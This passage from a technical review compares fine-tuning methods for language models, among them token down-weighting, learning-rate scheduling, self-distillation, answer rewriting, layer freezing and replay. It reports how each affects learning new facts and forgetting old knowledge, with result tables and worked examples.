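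For Galician, GPT-5.2 translated a set of English instructions and responses. A language model then judged each fine-tuned model's answers against the original model's. The score counts wins plus half of the ties, so the original model scores 50 by definition.

| Method | Qwen3-4B, score (%) | Gain kept (%) | Old tests | Llama-3-8B, score (%) | Gain kept (%) | Old tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
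| SFT | 89.0 | 100 | −14.3 | 97.0 | 100 | −8.5 |
| STM | 81.5 | 81 | −1.0 | 95.0 | 96 | −4.0 |
| DFT | 80.0 | 77 | +2.4 | 93.5 | 93 | −8.6 |
| TALR | 77.5 | 71 | −0.9 | 93.0 | 91 | −3.8 |
| FLOW | 90.0 | 103 | −12.3 | 94.5 | 95 | −17.8 |

Repetition is again part of the explanation, since common Galician words and endings recur throughout the training text. STM still trains on any occurrence to which the model assigns a probability of at least 0.4, and this can make the harder occurrences more likely too.

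The measure also misses some of the cost. Prashant and colleagues told the judge to ignore whether a response was correct or helpful and to consider only whether it was in Galician, how natural it sounded and whether it stayed in Galician throughout. A false statement in fluent Galician would score higher than a true one in Spanish. Failing to learn "xofre" (sulphur) would lower a model's score only if it made the answers sound less natural.

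Comparing each model only with the original makes the differences look even smaller. Llama-3-8B scores 97 with SFT and 95 with STM, so both versions almost always beat the original, but the scores don't show by how much. Comparing the two versions directly would show more.

### Suppression does not always prevent forgetting

FLOW caused less forgetting than SFT with Qwen3-4B on all three tasks, but more with Llama-3-8B on all three. After Galician training, Llama-3-8B's score on HellaSwag, the common-sense test, fell 31.8 points with FLOW and 12.2 with SFT. Summed over the six combinations of model and task, the losses were 67.1 points with FLOW and 61.9 with SFT. DFT reduced forgetting with Qwen3-4B, but made almost no difference with Llama-3-8B on chemistry or Galician.

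Some of these differences may be noise. The changes in Llama-3-8B's IFEval score after Galician training are all close to multiples of 4.17 points, as they would be on a sample of 24 prompts. If the sample was that small, two prompts account for about half of the average loss under STM.

Prashant and colleagues also ran three evaluations of Qwen3-4B that the four-test average does not include. TruthfulQA measures whether the model favors true answers over common misconceptions. HaluEval measures whether it can identify which of two answers contains invented information. For calibration, the model gives its confidence in each TruthfulQA answer. The Brier score is the average squared difference between that confidence and the result (1 if correct, 0 if not), so higher is worse. The table shows the changes after training on the invented authors.

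| Method | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | −13.9 | −9.8 | +14.7 |
| STM | −0.7 | +3.7 | +1.9 |
| DFT | −4.9 | +2.7 | +6.7 |
| TALR | −5.4 | +5.1 | +12.7 |
| FLOW | −11.7 | −8.2 | +12.8 |

TALR taught the model less than a third of what SFT did, but harmed its calibration almost as much.

The Galician results are less favourable to STM. After STM training, Qwen3-4B's average on the four general tests fell by only one point, but its TruthfulQA score fell by 12.0 points and its HaluEval score by 21.3. SFT lowered the same two scores by less, 7.8 and 18.8 points. The comparison with SFT is uncertain because the published figures for SFT and FLOW are identical on all three reliability measures, which could be a copying error. STM's losses still show that a model can become less reliable while keeping its general test scores.

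### Keeping facts out by freezing layers

A developer can also block new facts without changing the loss, by freezing some of the model's parameters. Kaplan and colleagues tried this on the small Qwen model, giving every token full weight and using the same mixture of known and unknown facts as in their main experiment. Besides attention layers, language models have feed-forward layers, which process each position in the text separately. Earlier research found evidence that both kinds of layer store facts, but they seem to play different roles.

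| Parameters trained | New facts (%) | Known facts in training (%) | Held-out known facts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention layers | 1.0 | 94.6 | 93.1 |
| Feed-forward layers, output matrix | 8.6 | 95.6 | 91.8 |
| Feed-forward layers, two input matrices | 24.2 | 97.7 | 88.3 |
| Feed-forward layers, all | 94.1 | 99.7 | 78.2 |
| All layers | 94.6 | 99.0 | 78.0 |
| All layers, known facts only | – | 99.9 | 95.8 |

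Training only the attention layers taught the model to answer questions in the expected format but almost none of the new facts, and the model forgot very little. For the versions that learned more, each additional ten percentage points of new facts learned came with a drop of 1.6 to 2.1 points on the held-out known facts.

The relationship is not exact. When Kaplan and colleagues trained individual parts of the attention layers, two of the resulting versions learned less than 1 per cent of the new facts but scored only 90.1 per cent on the held-out ones, perhaps because they had not fully learned the answer format. Kaplan and colleagues also write in an appendix that training all the attention parameters together is not enough to limit forgetting, which contradicts their own results, where that version ranked highest of those trained on new facts.

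This experiment is further evidence that high loss alone does not cause forgetting. The model answered only 1 per cent of the unknown training questions correctly, so many of the answer tokens must have stayed hard throughout. These tokens contributed to every gradient at full weight, yet accuracy on the held-out facts stayed at 93 per cent. The model forgot old facts when its trainable parameters could fit the new ones.

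### Strong and weak starting ability

Prashant and colleagues chose tasks that their models did badly on, whereas Wu, Tam and colleagues mostly chose tasks that theirs could already do. *Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two situations directly. They measured how well prepared a model was by the average probability it gave to the training tokens before fine-tuning. They then trained it with either the usual loss or −p, which is essentially the same as DFT.

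The puzzles in the table show text drawn in large letters made of keyboard characters, and an answer counts only if it is exactly right. The language results are averages over Marathi, Telugu, Nepali, Swahili, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu.

| Task | Model | Mean probability before training | Before (%) | SFT (%) | −p (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, five tests | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.81 | 20.2 | 22.7 | 36.5 |
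| Mathematics, five tests | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 0.9 | 6.5 | 10.6 |
| Medicine, ten tests | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.53 | 21.9 | 47.2 | 45.9 |
| Medicine, ten tests | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.56 | 18.6 | 35.1 | 35.0 |
| Text puzzles | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.07 | 0.0 | 35.2 | 0.0 |
| Text puzzles | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.01 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| Seven languages | Llama-3.1-8B | not given | 7.1 | 16.1 | 11.5 |
| Seven languages | Qwen2.5-7B | not given | 7.7 | 16.2 | 13.3 |

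Down-weighting hard tokens helped on mathematics, made little difference on medicine and prevented learning on the puzzles. It even made Qwen2.5-7B worse. The model scored 44.9 before training, 82.5 after SFT and 10.2 after training with −p, on a scale of 0 to 100 for how closely an answer resembles the correct text. On mathematics, keeping the usual loss but dropping tokens with a probability below 0.2 worked about as well as −p, so the low-probability tokens seem to have held SFT back.

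Li and colleagues also varied the strength of suppression, using weights of the form p^α. Training with α near 0 is nearly the same as SFT, and α = 1 gives the −p loss. A token with a probability of 0.001 gets a weight of 0.5 at α = 0.1 and 0.001 at α = 1. On mathematics, accuracy improved until α reached about 1. On the puzzles, the best setting was 0.1, the lowest they tried, and performance fell quickly as α approached 1.

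The contrast is probably smaller than it looks in the table. For mathematics, the researchers sampled answers at random from the model's probabilities, which favours DFT, as Sabbaghi and colleagues' comparison showed. For medicine and the puzzles, they always took the most probable token. The puzzle result also depends heavily on one model, since the other three solved fewer than 2 per cent of the puzzles even with SFT.

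The seven languages help check the Galician result because their test asks questions about general knowledge and reasoning, so fluency alone is not enough to score well. Training with −p kept 49 per cent of SFT's gain with Llama-3.1-8B and 66 per cent with Qwen2.5-7B. In the Galician test, DFT kept 93 per cent with Llama-3-8B and 77 per cent with Qwen3-4B. The difference fits the suspicion that the Galician judge missed some of the harm from suppression. However, it could also be explained by Galician having far closer relatives among the languages the models knew well. The scores in the seven languages were also low. Each question has up to ten options, so random guessing would score about 10 per cent, and some of the improvement may come from learning to give a valid answer.

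Larger models may lose less from suppression on general tasks. Li and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen2.5 on general instructions, and a judge compared the −p and SFT versions of each. The −p version won 41 per cent of comparisons at 3 billion parameters, 50 per cent at 7 billion and 57 per cent at 14 billion, although the learning rate also differed between sizes. Prashant and colleagues tested no models above 8 billion parameters. A larger model will have learned about more real people, but it still can't infer an invented person's birthplace.

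Li and colleagues recommend checking the average probability of the training tokens before choosing a loss, but that average can mislead when the training data contains new facts. Suppose the answer is "Tobin Halvorsby was born in Paramaribo" and the question includes his name. The model can copy the five tokens of the name at a probability of about 0.99 each. With the earlier illustrative figures for the other tokens, the average is 0.74, close to the values for mathematics. By that measure the developer should down-weight hard tokens, but "Par", the token that determines the birthplace, has a probability of only 0.002. Li and colleagues acknowledge that probability is an imperfect guide to ability, particularly when a model is confidently wrong.

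### When refusing new facts is the right choice

Many developers fine-tune a model to change how it answers, not what it knows. Kaplan and colleagues tested this with 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction-following dataset that includes facts only incidentally. A judge preferred the original model's answers to the reference answers in 39 per cent of cases. SFT raised that to 50.5 per cent, and training only the attention layers raised it to 47.2 per cent.

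Accuracy on 229 held-out facts ended at 79.5 per cent with SFT and 86.0 per cent with attention-only training, which freezes the other layers. Attention-only training therefore preserved about 15 more facts, but it lowered answer quality by about three points. Repeated runs differed by one or two points. That is a reasonable trade for a developer who wants to change style or format. A developer who can identify the unknown facts in the training data can get a similar result by filtering them out.

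Privacy is a second reason. Support conversations, for example, may contain customers' names and addresses that a chatbot should never repeat. *TOFU* introduces a dataset for studying unlearning, which means removing particular facts from a model after training. None of the four standard methods it tested worked well. Preventing the model from learning private details is therefore probably easier than removing them later, although a low score on a multiple-choice test would not prove that the model had stored nothing.

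Suppression can also protect a model from wrong labels. Li and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, using either the original labels or a version in which they had changed some of them.

| Model | Before (%) | Correct labels, SFT (%) | Correct labels, −p (%) | Some wrong labels, SFT (%) | Some wrong labels, −p (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.0 | 91.0 | 86.2 | 27.2 | 85.0 |
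| Qwen2.5-14B | 82.2 | 95.0 | 93.4 | 27.0 | 91.6 |

Down-weighting hard tokens roughly halved the smaller model's improvement when the labels were correct. When some labels were wrong, it kept the score from falling almost to 25 per cent, the level expected from guessing. A fall that large is surprising, because Li and colleagues describe the amount of label noise as small.

This protection depends on what the model already knows. Both models could answer more than 80 per cent of the questions before training, so they usually gave correct labels a high probability and wrong ones a low probability. For Halvorsby's birthplace, the true town and a false one would both start with a low probability, and the −p loss would slow the learning of both.

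## How to learn hard tokens with less forgetting

To learn where Tobin Halvorsby was born, a model needs the token "Par" in its training loss. The developer can still limit forgetting by changing the size of the training steps, how far the model's other predictions can move, the wording of the text, which parameters training updates, or how much old material is in the mixture.

### Smaller steps while the loss is high

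Prashant and colleagues base a learning-rate schedule, called FINCH, on their limit on forgetting, which grows with the learning rate times the square root of the loss. To keep that product constant, they set

learning rate = base rate ÷ √(average loss)

up to a maximum of 0.00005. At an average loss of 4 nats the square root is 2, so the rate is half the base rate. At 0.25 nats the square root is 0.5, so the rate is twice the base rate. With a base rate of 0.00001, the learning rate would rise from 0.000005 to 0.00002 between those two points, and reach the maximum at a loss of 0.04.

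The running average combines nine-tenths of its previous value with one-tenth of the current batch's loss, so a single hard batch has little effect. If the average is 1 nat and the next batch has a loss of 4, the average rises to 1.3 and the learning rate drops by 12 per cent. FINCH mostly starts with a low learning rate and raises it as the model learns. The usual schedule, which Prashant and colleagues used for the other methods, peaks after the first 5 per cent of training, when the loss is still high, and then declines. A slow start makes sense given that Zucchet and colleagues' small model lost most of its old facts within about a hundred steps, before it had learned the new ones.

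FINCH gives every token in a batch full weight, so the four hard tokens in the Halvorsby sentence still supply 60 per cent of the push. AdamW largely undoes gradient clipping, but it doesn't undo FINCH's change to the learning rate, because it applies the learning rate after rescaling the gradient.

Each cell in the table gives the target score, followed by the mean change in points on the four general tests.

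| Task and model | SFT | SFT, low learning rate | LoRA | FINCH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented authors, Qwen3-4B | 83.5 / −9.6 | 65.8 / −1.5 | 82.3 / −7.4 | 83.3 / +0.1 |
| Invented authors, Llama-3-8B | 83.3 / −9.0 | 69.5 / −1.4 | 82.0 / −5.3 | 84.3 / −1.2 |
| Chemistry, Qwen3-4B | 62.5 / −10.9 | 56.7 / +0.6 | 51.7 / −2.1 | 65.0 / −1.6 |
| Chemistry, Llama-3-8B | 55.8 / −9.6 | 51.7 / −0.1 | 53.3 / −2.1 | 56.7 / +1.7 |
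| Galician, Qwen3-4B | 89.0 / −14.3 | 77.5 / −0.7 | 90.5 / −13.4 | 90.0 / −2.4 |
| Galician, Llama-3-8B | 97.0 / −8.5 | 94.0 / −1.8 | 97.0 / −6.1 | 98.5 / −0.5 |

FINCH learned about as much as SFT, or more, in all six cases. Prashant and colleagues report that it reduced forgetting by 93 per cent on average. They get this figure by adding up the six changes, which gives a total loss of 61.9 points for SFT and 3.9 for FINCH, so FINCH's gains in two cases offset some of its losses in the other four. This offsetting makes little difference, since the reduction is still 89 per cent if we count only the falls on individual tests.

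By the same calculation, SFT at a low learning rate loses only 4.9 points, a reduction of 92 per cent. FINCH's advantage over a low rate is therefore that it learns 4.5 to 17.5 points more. Some of that gap may come from the limit of five passes through the data, since Marek and colleagues found that halving the learning rate roughly doubles the number of steps a model needs. A low rate with more passes might catch up on some tasks, but training would take longer.

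FINCH protected reliability less completely. After Qwen3-4B learned about the invented authors with FINCH, its TruthfulQA score fell by 2.6 points, compared with 13.9 under SFT, and its HaluEval score rose by 3.3. But its calibration, measured by Brier score, worsened by 9.1 points, compared with 14.7 under SFT. On chemistry, FINCH harmed calibration slightly more than SFT did (2.6 points against 1.4).

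The method adds almost no computation, because the training program already computes the loss. The developer has to search for a good base rate, as with any learning rate.

### Holding the model's outputs in place

Kaplan and colleagues limit forgetting with self-distillation, which trains a model partly on the predictions of an earlier copy of itself. They first train the model for one pass on known facts, so that it learns the question format, and keep a frozen copy as the teacher. The model then trains on known and unknown facts together with the loss

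loss = token loss + λ × KL(teacher‖model)

where the second term penalises the model for moving its predictions away from the teacher's on the training text.

Unlike masking or down-weighting, the penalty hardly affects a hard token at first. If tᵢ is the teacher's probability for token i, the gradient for that token's score is

(pᵢ − qᵢ) + λ(pᵢ − tᵢ)

When training on the new facts begins, the model and the teacher make the same predictions, so the second part is zero and "Par" gets the same push as under SFT. The penalty grows as the model departs from the teacher. With λ = 1, the value that Kaplan and colleagues use, the two parts balance when the probability of "Par" is about 0.5. That is enough to make it the most likely token, although the model would be much less confident of it than after SFT. (They also sharpen both sets of predictions before comparing them, which moves the balance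 to between 0.5 and 0.63, depending on how the teacher spreads its probability.)

With self-distillation, the small Qwen model's accuracy on held-out known facts fell from a peak of 93 per cent to 91, compared with 78 under SFT. The model learned 93.4 per cent of the new facts, against 94.6 under SFT. With Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on known facts ended at about 95 per cent, roughly 10 points higher than with SFT. Self-distillation helped even more with partly known facts, of which the small model answered 58 per cent correctly, compared with 43 per cent after SFT. It did not help with weakly known facts.

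The results depend on the choice of teacher. When Kaplan and colleagues used the model from before any fine-tuning as the teacher, the student learned the new facts slowly and did worst on the known ones, perhaps because the penalty also hindered it from learning the question format. Teachers taken from after the first pass had already started to forget.

### Why penalising weight change works less well

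A developer could instead penalise changes in the weights. Kaplan and colleagues tried several such penalties on the same facts. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) puts a larger penalty on changes to weights that matter more for old predictions. The table shows each method at its best setting.

| Method | Held-out known facts (%) | New facts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 78.0 | 94.6 |
| Weight decay | 80.4 | 90.9 |
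| Penalty on distance from an earlier copy's weights | 80.9 | 94.9 |
| EWC | 82.6 | 94.8 |
| LoRA | 83.4 | 94.8 |
| Self-distillation | 90.8 | 93.4 |

A much stronger EWC penalty raised accuracy on the known facts to 86.9 per cent, but the model learned only 44.4 per cent of the new ones.

Kaplan and colleagues explain the difference with their simplified memory, in which learning a fact about a new name damages an old fact in proportion to the overlap between the two names. The size of the weight change depends on the new name and its answer, not on its overlap with old names. In the two-country example, teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece takes a weight change of the same size as teaching it the same fact about a random code. A penalty on the size of the change is therefore equal for both, even though only the change for Bergadena would make the model place Milan in Greece.

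The two updates change the model's outputs by very different amounts. Suppose the training data includes Turin, which the teacher places in Italy with 95 per cent probability, and Turin overlaps with the new names as much as Milan does. Learning about Bergadena would cut that probability to 36 per cent, a KL divergence of 0.79 nats. Learning about the code would cut it only to 92 per cent, a divergence of 0.005 nats. The penalty on outputs is therefore about 150 times as large for the harmful Bergadena update.

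This doesn't explain why self-distillation also beats SFT, which trained on the same known facts and would likewise push Turin back towards Italy. One likely reason is that SFT keeps raising the probability of a new answer long after it ranks first. If SFT raises the probability of Greece for Bergadena from 10 to 99 per cent, the memory model predicts that the probability of Italy for Milan falls to 8 per cent. With self-distillation at λ = 1, Greece would settle at 55 per cent, and Italy would remain the answer for Milan at 74 per cent.

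Another experiment suggests that the teacher's most likely alternatives matter most for limiting forgetting. Kaplan and colleagues applied the penalty to only 76 tokens at each position. In a test with 10,000 invented places, accuracy on known facts fell by about 3 points when these were the teacher's most probable tokens and by about 10 points, as with SFT, when they were chosen at random.

Self-distillation keeps a second copy of the model in memory and runs it on every batch. Computing the gradient takes about twice as much work as running the model, so the extra run adds roughly a third to the computation. Sorting the facts into known and unknown would add more, but may not be necessary. Kaplan and colleagues did not sort the Alpaca instructions for training, and self-distillation still left accuracy on held-out facts at 85.2 per cent, compared with 79.5 per cent for SFT. A judge also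 preferred its answers slightly more often.

### Rewriting the training text

To remove the hard tokens that come only from unfamiliar wording, *MIXSD* has the original model rewrite the training answers. The model predicts each token twice, once with the correct answer in its prompt and once without it. The program adds the unaided prediction to the text with probability λ and the aided one otherwise, then moves on to the next token. Ordinary SFT then trains the model on the finished text.

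For a question about Halvorsby's birthplace, the aided model would predict "Par" because it is given the answer. The unaided model would probably predict another town. At λ = 0.3, the program has a 30 per cent chance of using that wrong prediction, so it checks each finished answer and tries up to ten more times if it is wrong. This works well for one new fact, but an answer with ten such tokens would have a 3 per cent chance of getting them all right in one attempt, and about a 27 per cent chance within eleven attempts. The method discards examples that never pass, so long texts full of new names could lose much of their content.

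In the main experiment, Qwen3 models were trained on facts about invented people, places and organisations. Recall is the share of training facts the model could reproduce. General ability is the average score on three mathematics tests, a programming test and MMLU.

| Training | 4B model, recall (%) | 4B model, general ability | 1.7B model, recall (%) | 1.7B model, general ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
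| None | 0 | 82.6 | 0 | 56.5 |
| SFT | 100 | 43.2 | 99 | 14.3 |
| MixSD, λ = 0 | 99 | 76.4 | 96 | 8.6 |
| MixSD, λ = 0.3 | 94 | 74.3 | 100 | 39.9 |
| MixSD, λ = 0.5 | 89 | 77.5 | 97 | 40.3 |
| MixSD, λ = 0.7 | 85 | 79.9 | 71 | 36.1 |

With the 4B model, rewriting the answers with the fact always in view kept nearly all the recall and most of the general ability. Using more unaided tokens mostly improved general ability but reduced recall. At λ = 0, however, the 1.7B model did worse on the general tests than it did after SFT.

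The share of hard tokens doesn't explain that failure. At λ = 0, about 13 per cent of the tokens in the 1.7B model's rewritten text had a loss above 8 nats. The share was 12 per cent for an 8B model, but its general ability fell only from 72.2 to 66.7. *MIXSD* suggests that a model needs a certain level of ability to learn from text that mixes two sets of predictions, but the 1.7B model did better with mixing than without it.

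Much of the benefit comes from preserving how the model answers. After SFT on short factual answers, the 4B model's score on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, fell from 92.6 to 23.4, while its programming score barely changed. On MMLU, the model scored 77.6 before training, 68.1 after SFT, 68.8 after MixSD at λ = 0 and 50.4 after MixSD at λ = 0.3. The averages therefore reflect whether the model still works through a problem more than whether it has kept its knowledge.

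The models' mistakes support this reading. A 1.7B model trained by SFT on a larger set of invented facts got almost every MMLU question wrong. In 51 per cent of those errors it used one of the invented names, and in another 48 per cent it gave a short answer with little or no reasoning. After training with MixSD, at least 71 per cent of the errors were ordinary reasoning mistakes.

MixSD also keeps the hard tokens that carry the facts, diluting them with easy ones instead of suppressing them. In the experiment with the 4B model, the original answers contained 572 tokens with a loss above 8 nats, which was 28 per cent of the text. At λ = 0.3, the rewritten answers contained 1,492 such tokens, but the text was about nineteen times as long, so they made up only 4 per cent of it. The rewritten answers included 97 per cent of the distinct hard tokens from the original ones.

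MixSD reduced learning more on real facts. The 4B model trained for one pass on SimpleQA, a set of obscure general-knowledge questions. Its accuracy rose from 3.4 to 18.8 per cent with SFT, but only to 10.5 per cent with MixSD at λ = 0.3. Its general-ability score was 26.6 after SFT and 76.2 after MixSD. MixSD also requires generating the training text once, before training begins.

### The direction of the weight change

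*MIXSD* also measures whether an update changes the parameters to which the model's predictions are most sensitive. For each parameter i, it estimates the sensitivity Fᵢ as the average squared gradient over 979 examples from the general tests. If Δᵢ is the change in the parameter, the Fisher-weighted displacement is Σ FᵢΔᵢ². Dividing this by the unweighted displacement, Σ Δᵢ², and by the average sensitivity gives an alignment ratio:

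R = (Σ FᵢΔᵢ² ÷ Σ Δᵢ²) ÷ average F

Suppose a model has two parameters with sensitivities of 9 and 1, so the average is 5. Changing only the first gives R = 1.8, and changing only the second by the same amount gives R = 0.2.

Across about 40 saved versions of each model, the correlation between R and forgetting was 0.56 for the 1.7B model, 0.82 for the 4B and 0.57 for the 8B. For unweighted displacement, it was 0.34, 0.02 and 0.10. When the 4B model learned the invented facts, its unweighted displacement was more than twice as large with MixSD at λ = 0.3 as with SFT (63.5 against 28.2), but its general ability fell by 8.4 points, compared with 39.4 for SFT.

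This adds to Wu, Tam and colleagues' evidence that the size of the weight change predicts damage poorly. But the sensitivities come from the same five tests that measure the forgetting, which favours R, and the saved versions are not independent. R also fails badly for a 1.7B model trained by another method, which had a ratio of only 0.49 but lost 51.5 points, more than with SFT. Its weights moved about twenty times as far as with SFT, so the size of the change can still matter when it is extreme.

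### Learning from the model's own answers

That other method was on-policy self-distillation, which trains the model on answers it writes during training. Reinforcement learning also uses the model's own answers and often causes less forgetting than SFT, but it can fail to teach a new name. With the probabilities in the Halvorsby example, the model would write "Paramaribo" as the birthplace about once in a thousand attempts. If it writes eight answers per question, the chance that at least one is correct is 0.8 per cent. The chance that at least one gets all five tokens of his name right is about one in 100 million. When all eight answers are wrong and get the same reward, the model learns nothing from comparing them.

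A model can learn a token it didn't write from a copy of itself that has the correct answer in its prompt. The copy with the answer is the teacher, and the one without it is the student. Suppose the student writes "Tobin Halvorsby was born in Oslo". After "born in", the teacher assigns a probability of 0.98 to "Par", the start of the correct answer, while the student assigns it 0.002. Training compares the probabilities that the two copies assign to every possible next token, so it can raise the student's probability of "Par" even though the student wrote "Oslo".

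The size of this push depends on the direction of the KL divergence. With KL(teacher‖student), the gradient for the score of "Par" is p − t, or −0.98. With KL(student‖teacher), it is

p × (ln(p ÷ t) − KL(student‖teacher))

which comes to about −0.02 if the teacher shares out its remaining probability in the same proportions as the student. The push is then about fifty times weaker because the student's own low probability multiplies it, as in dynamic fine-tuning.

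Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues use this approach in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026). Their theory favours KL(student‖teacher), but they found KL(teacher‖student) worked best. They taught Qwen2.5-7B about natural disasters in 2025, after its training data ended, using about 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles and questions GPT-5 wrote about them. The teacher's weights were a running average of the student's, and its prompt contained the article and the answer.

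The table separates direct questions, which count as correct only if every detail is right, from indirect ones, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year.

| Method | Direct questions (%) | Indirect questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 0 |
| Training on the articles alone | 9 | 7 |
| SFT on questions and answers | 80 | 80 |
| Self-distillation | 89 | 98 |
| No training, correct article in the prompt | 91 | 100 |

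The model therefore learned more than it did with SFT and could use the facts more flexibly. When the teacher saw only the article, accuracy on direct questions fell to 75 per cent, so the worked answer also helped. The last row shows that a developer who can reliably find the right article may not need to train the model on its facts.

Shenfeld and colleagues report forgetting only for their experiments on learning skills, not for this one. Training on chemistry with SFT lowered the model's average score on six general tests from 65.5 to 53.4. Self-distillation lowered it only to 64.5 and also scored higher on chemistry (70.2 against 66.2). These results don't show how many old facts the model would lose while learning new ones.

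*MIXSD* provides some less favourable evidence on that question. On-policy self-distillation taught the 4B model all the invented facts and left its general ability at 60.6, better than SFT's 43.2 but worse than any version of MixSD. The 1.7B model also learned nearly all the facts, but its general ability fell to 5.1. The teacher had fixed weights, unlike the one in Shenfeld and colleagues' set-up. In their experiments, a fixed teacher did worse than one whose weights were a running average, but this doesn't show that the fixed teacher caused the loss of general ability in *MIXSD*.

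Self-distillation works less well with small models, because the teacher has to make good use of the fact in its prompt. On chemistry, it did worse than SFT with a 3B model, but four points better with a 7B model and seven points better with a 14B model. It took about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT and four times as long. The student also picked up phrases such as "Based on the text", although it was given no text. Leaving the first few tokens of each answer out of the loss fixed this, but if an answer begins with a new name, those are some of the tokens the model most needs to learn.

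### Training fewer parameters

LoRA represents the change to each weight matrix as the product of two much smaller matrices. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a LoRA of rank 64 has about 524,000 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. This saves memory, and every token still counts in the loss.

LoRA does not reliably protect against forgetting. It reduced total forgetting across Prashant and colleagues' six cases by 41 per cent. It learned nearly as much as SFT about the invented authors, but scored 11 points lower than SFT on chemistry with Qwen3-4B. After training on Galician, the same model lost 45.6 points on IFEval with LoRA and 25.1 with SFT. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiment, SFT lost 15 points on known facts, and LoRA prevented about 5 points of that loss. LoRA may be unreliable because damaging changes can be low-rank too. Palit and colleagues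 recovered most of the lost facts in their model by removing a single direction from the change in each weight matrix, and a LoRA update can still contain such a direction.

Yamaguchi and colleagues choose the parameters to freeze by looking at the old material. Their method, Source-Shielded Updates, runs the model on 500 examples from its earlier instruction training and scores each weight as

score = |weight| × size of its input

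where the size is the norm of the values that reach the weight across those examples. The method adds up the scores in each column of a weight matrix, which holds all the weights for one input feature, and freezes the half of the columns with the highest totals. The embeddings and output vectors remain trainable, so the model can still move the vectors of rare tokens.

They tested the method on OLMo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, using 200 million tokens of ordinary text in each of five languages: Nepali, Kyrgyz, Amharic, Hausa and Igbo. The table gives the average relative change in English chat and instruction-following.

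| Method | 7B model (%) | 13B model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | −34.1 | −32.3 |
| Updating only where the new text gives large gradients | −27.7 | −26.3 |
| Freezing a random half of the weights | −18.0 | −15.1 |
| AdaLoRA, a variant of LoRA | −9.0 | −6.1 |
| Source-Shielded Updates | −5.9 | −4.7 |

Source-Shielded Updates lowered performance on other English tasks by 3.4 per cent in the 7B model and 2.8 per cent in the 13B model, while full fine-tuning lowered it by 20.3 and 22.3 per cent. Source-Shielded Updates also gave better results than full fine-tuning on every test in the new languages for the 7B model, and on most of them for the 13B model. In these tests, freezing the weights that matter to old material reduced learning little or not at all. Choosing weights by their gradients on the new text protected English less well than choosing them at random.

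The method needs some old data, but 500 examples are far easier to obtain than a pretraining dataset. Developers who don't have the original examples might be able to use similar ones. The languages have many recurring patterns, so the results don't show whether a half-frozen model could learn thousands of isolated facts equally well.

### Reinforcement learning for a new language

Reinforcement learning can teach a model a language without requiring it to reproduce each word of a reference text. *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses it to teach Qwen3-4B to translate between Tibetan and Chinese and to write Tibetan headlines. The model writes eight answers to each prompt. A separate model turns each answer and the reference into vectors, and the reward depends mainly on how similar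 the vectors are. An answer also earns a reward for staying in one script.

Since any wording with the right meaning can score well, the model doesn't have to fit hard tokens that reflect only the translator's style. But it must write usable Tibetan before its answers can receive meaningful rewards, so Zhang and colleagues begin with SFT on 5,000 examples. The model's first training on hard tokens therefore uses the ordinary loss.

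After translation training, the model scored 5.15 points higher on a Chinese reading test than one trained with SFT alone. For headlines, its win rate with language-model judges was 16.1 per cent higher. But the learning rate in the reinforcement stage was 0.0000005, one-fortieth of the rate for SFT. A low rate considerably reduced forgetting in Prashant and colleagues' experiments, so the reading result doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the reward.

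The method would also need changes for other languages and for facts. Checking the script can separate Tibetan from Chinese, but not Galician from Spanish. Two sentences that differ only in Halvorsby's birthplace may have very similar vectors, so an answer with the wrong town could get almost as much reward as one with the right town.

### Replay

Replay, which mixes old data into the training set, keeps every hard token in the loss and adds a gradient that helps preserve the old predictions. Prashant and colleagues call it the most effective defence against forgetting, though they did not include it in their comparison. It requires only modest extra computation. If old text makes up a tenth of the mixture, the run is about 11 per cent longer.

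How well mixing in old material works depends on which material is included. Half of Kaplan and colleagues' training set was facts the model already knew, but with SFT the model still lost 15 points on other known facts. Training on the fact that Turin is in Italy corrects errors about Turin, but the model may still wrongly place Milan in Greece.

A developer without the old data can use the original model to reverse some of the forgetting after fine-tuning. Shenfeld and colleagues tested a method called re-invocation, in which the fine-tuned model answers general prompts and learns to match the original model's predictions on those answers. After SFT on chemistry had lowered the average on the general tests from 65.5 to 53.4, re-invocation raised it to 60.2, recovering a little over half of the loss. After training on the use of software tools, it recovered about four-fifths. The scores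 on chemistry and tool use fell by no more than 0.2 points. The method could work less well for newly learned facts, because the original model doesn't know them. A general prompt that touches on Halvorsby would train the model to forget him again.
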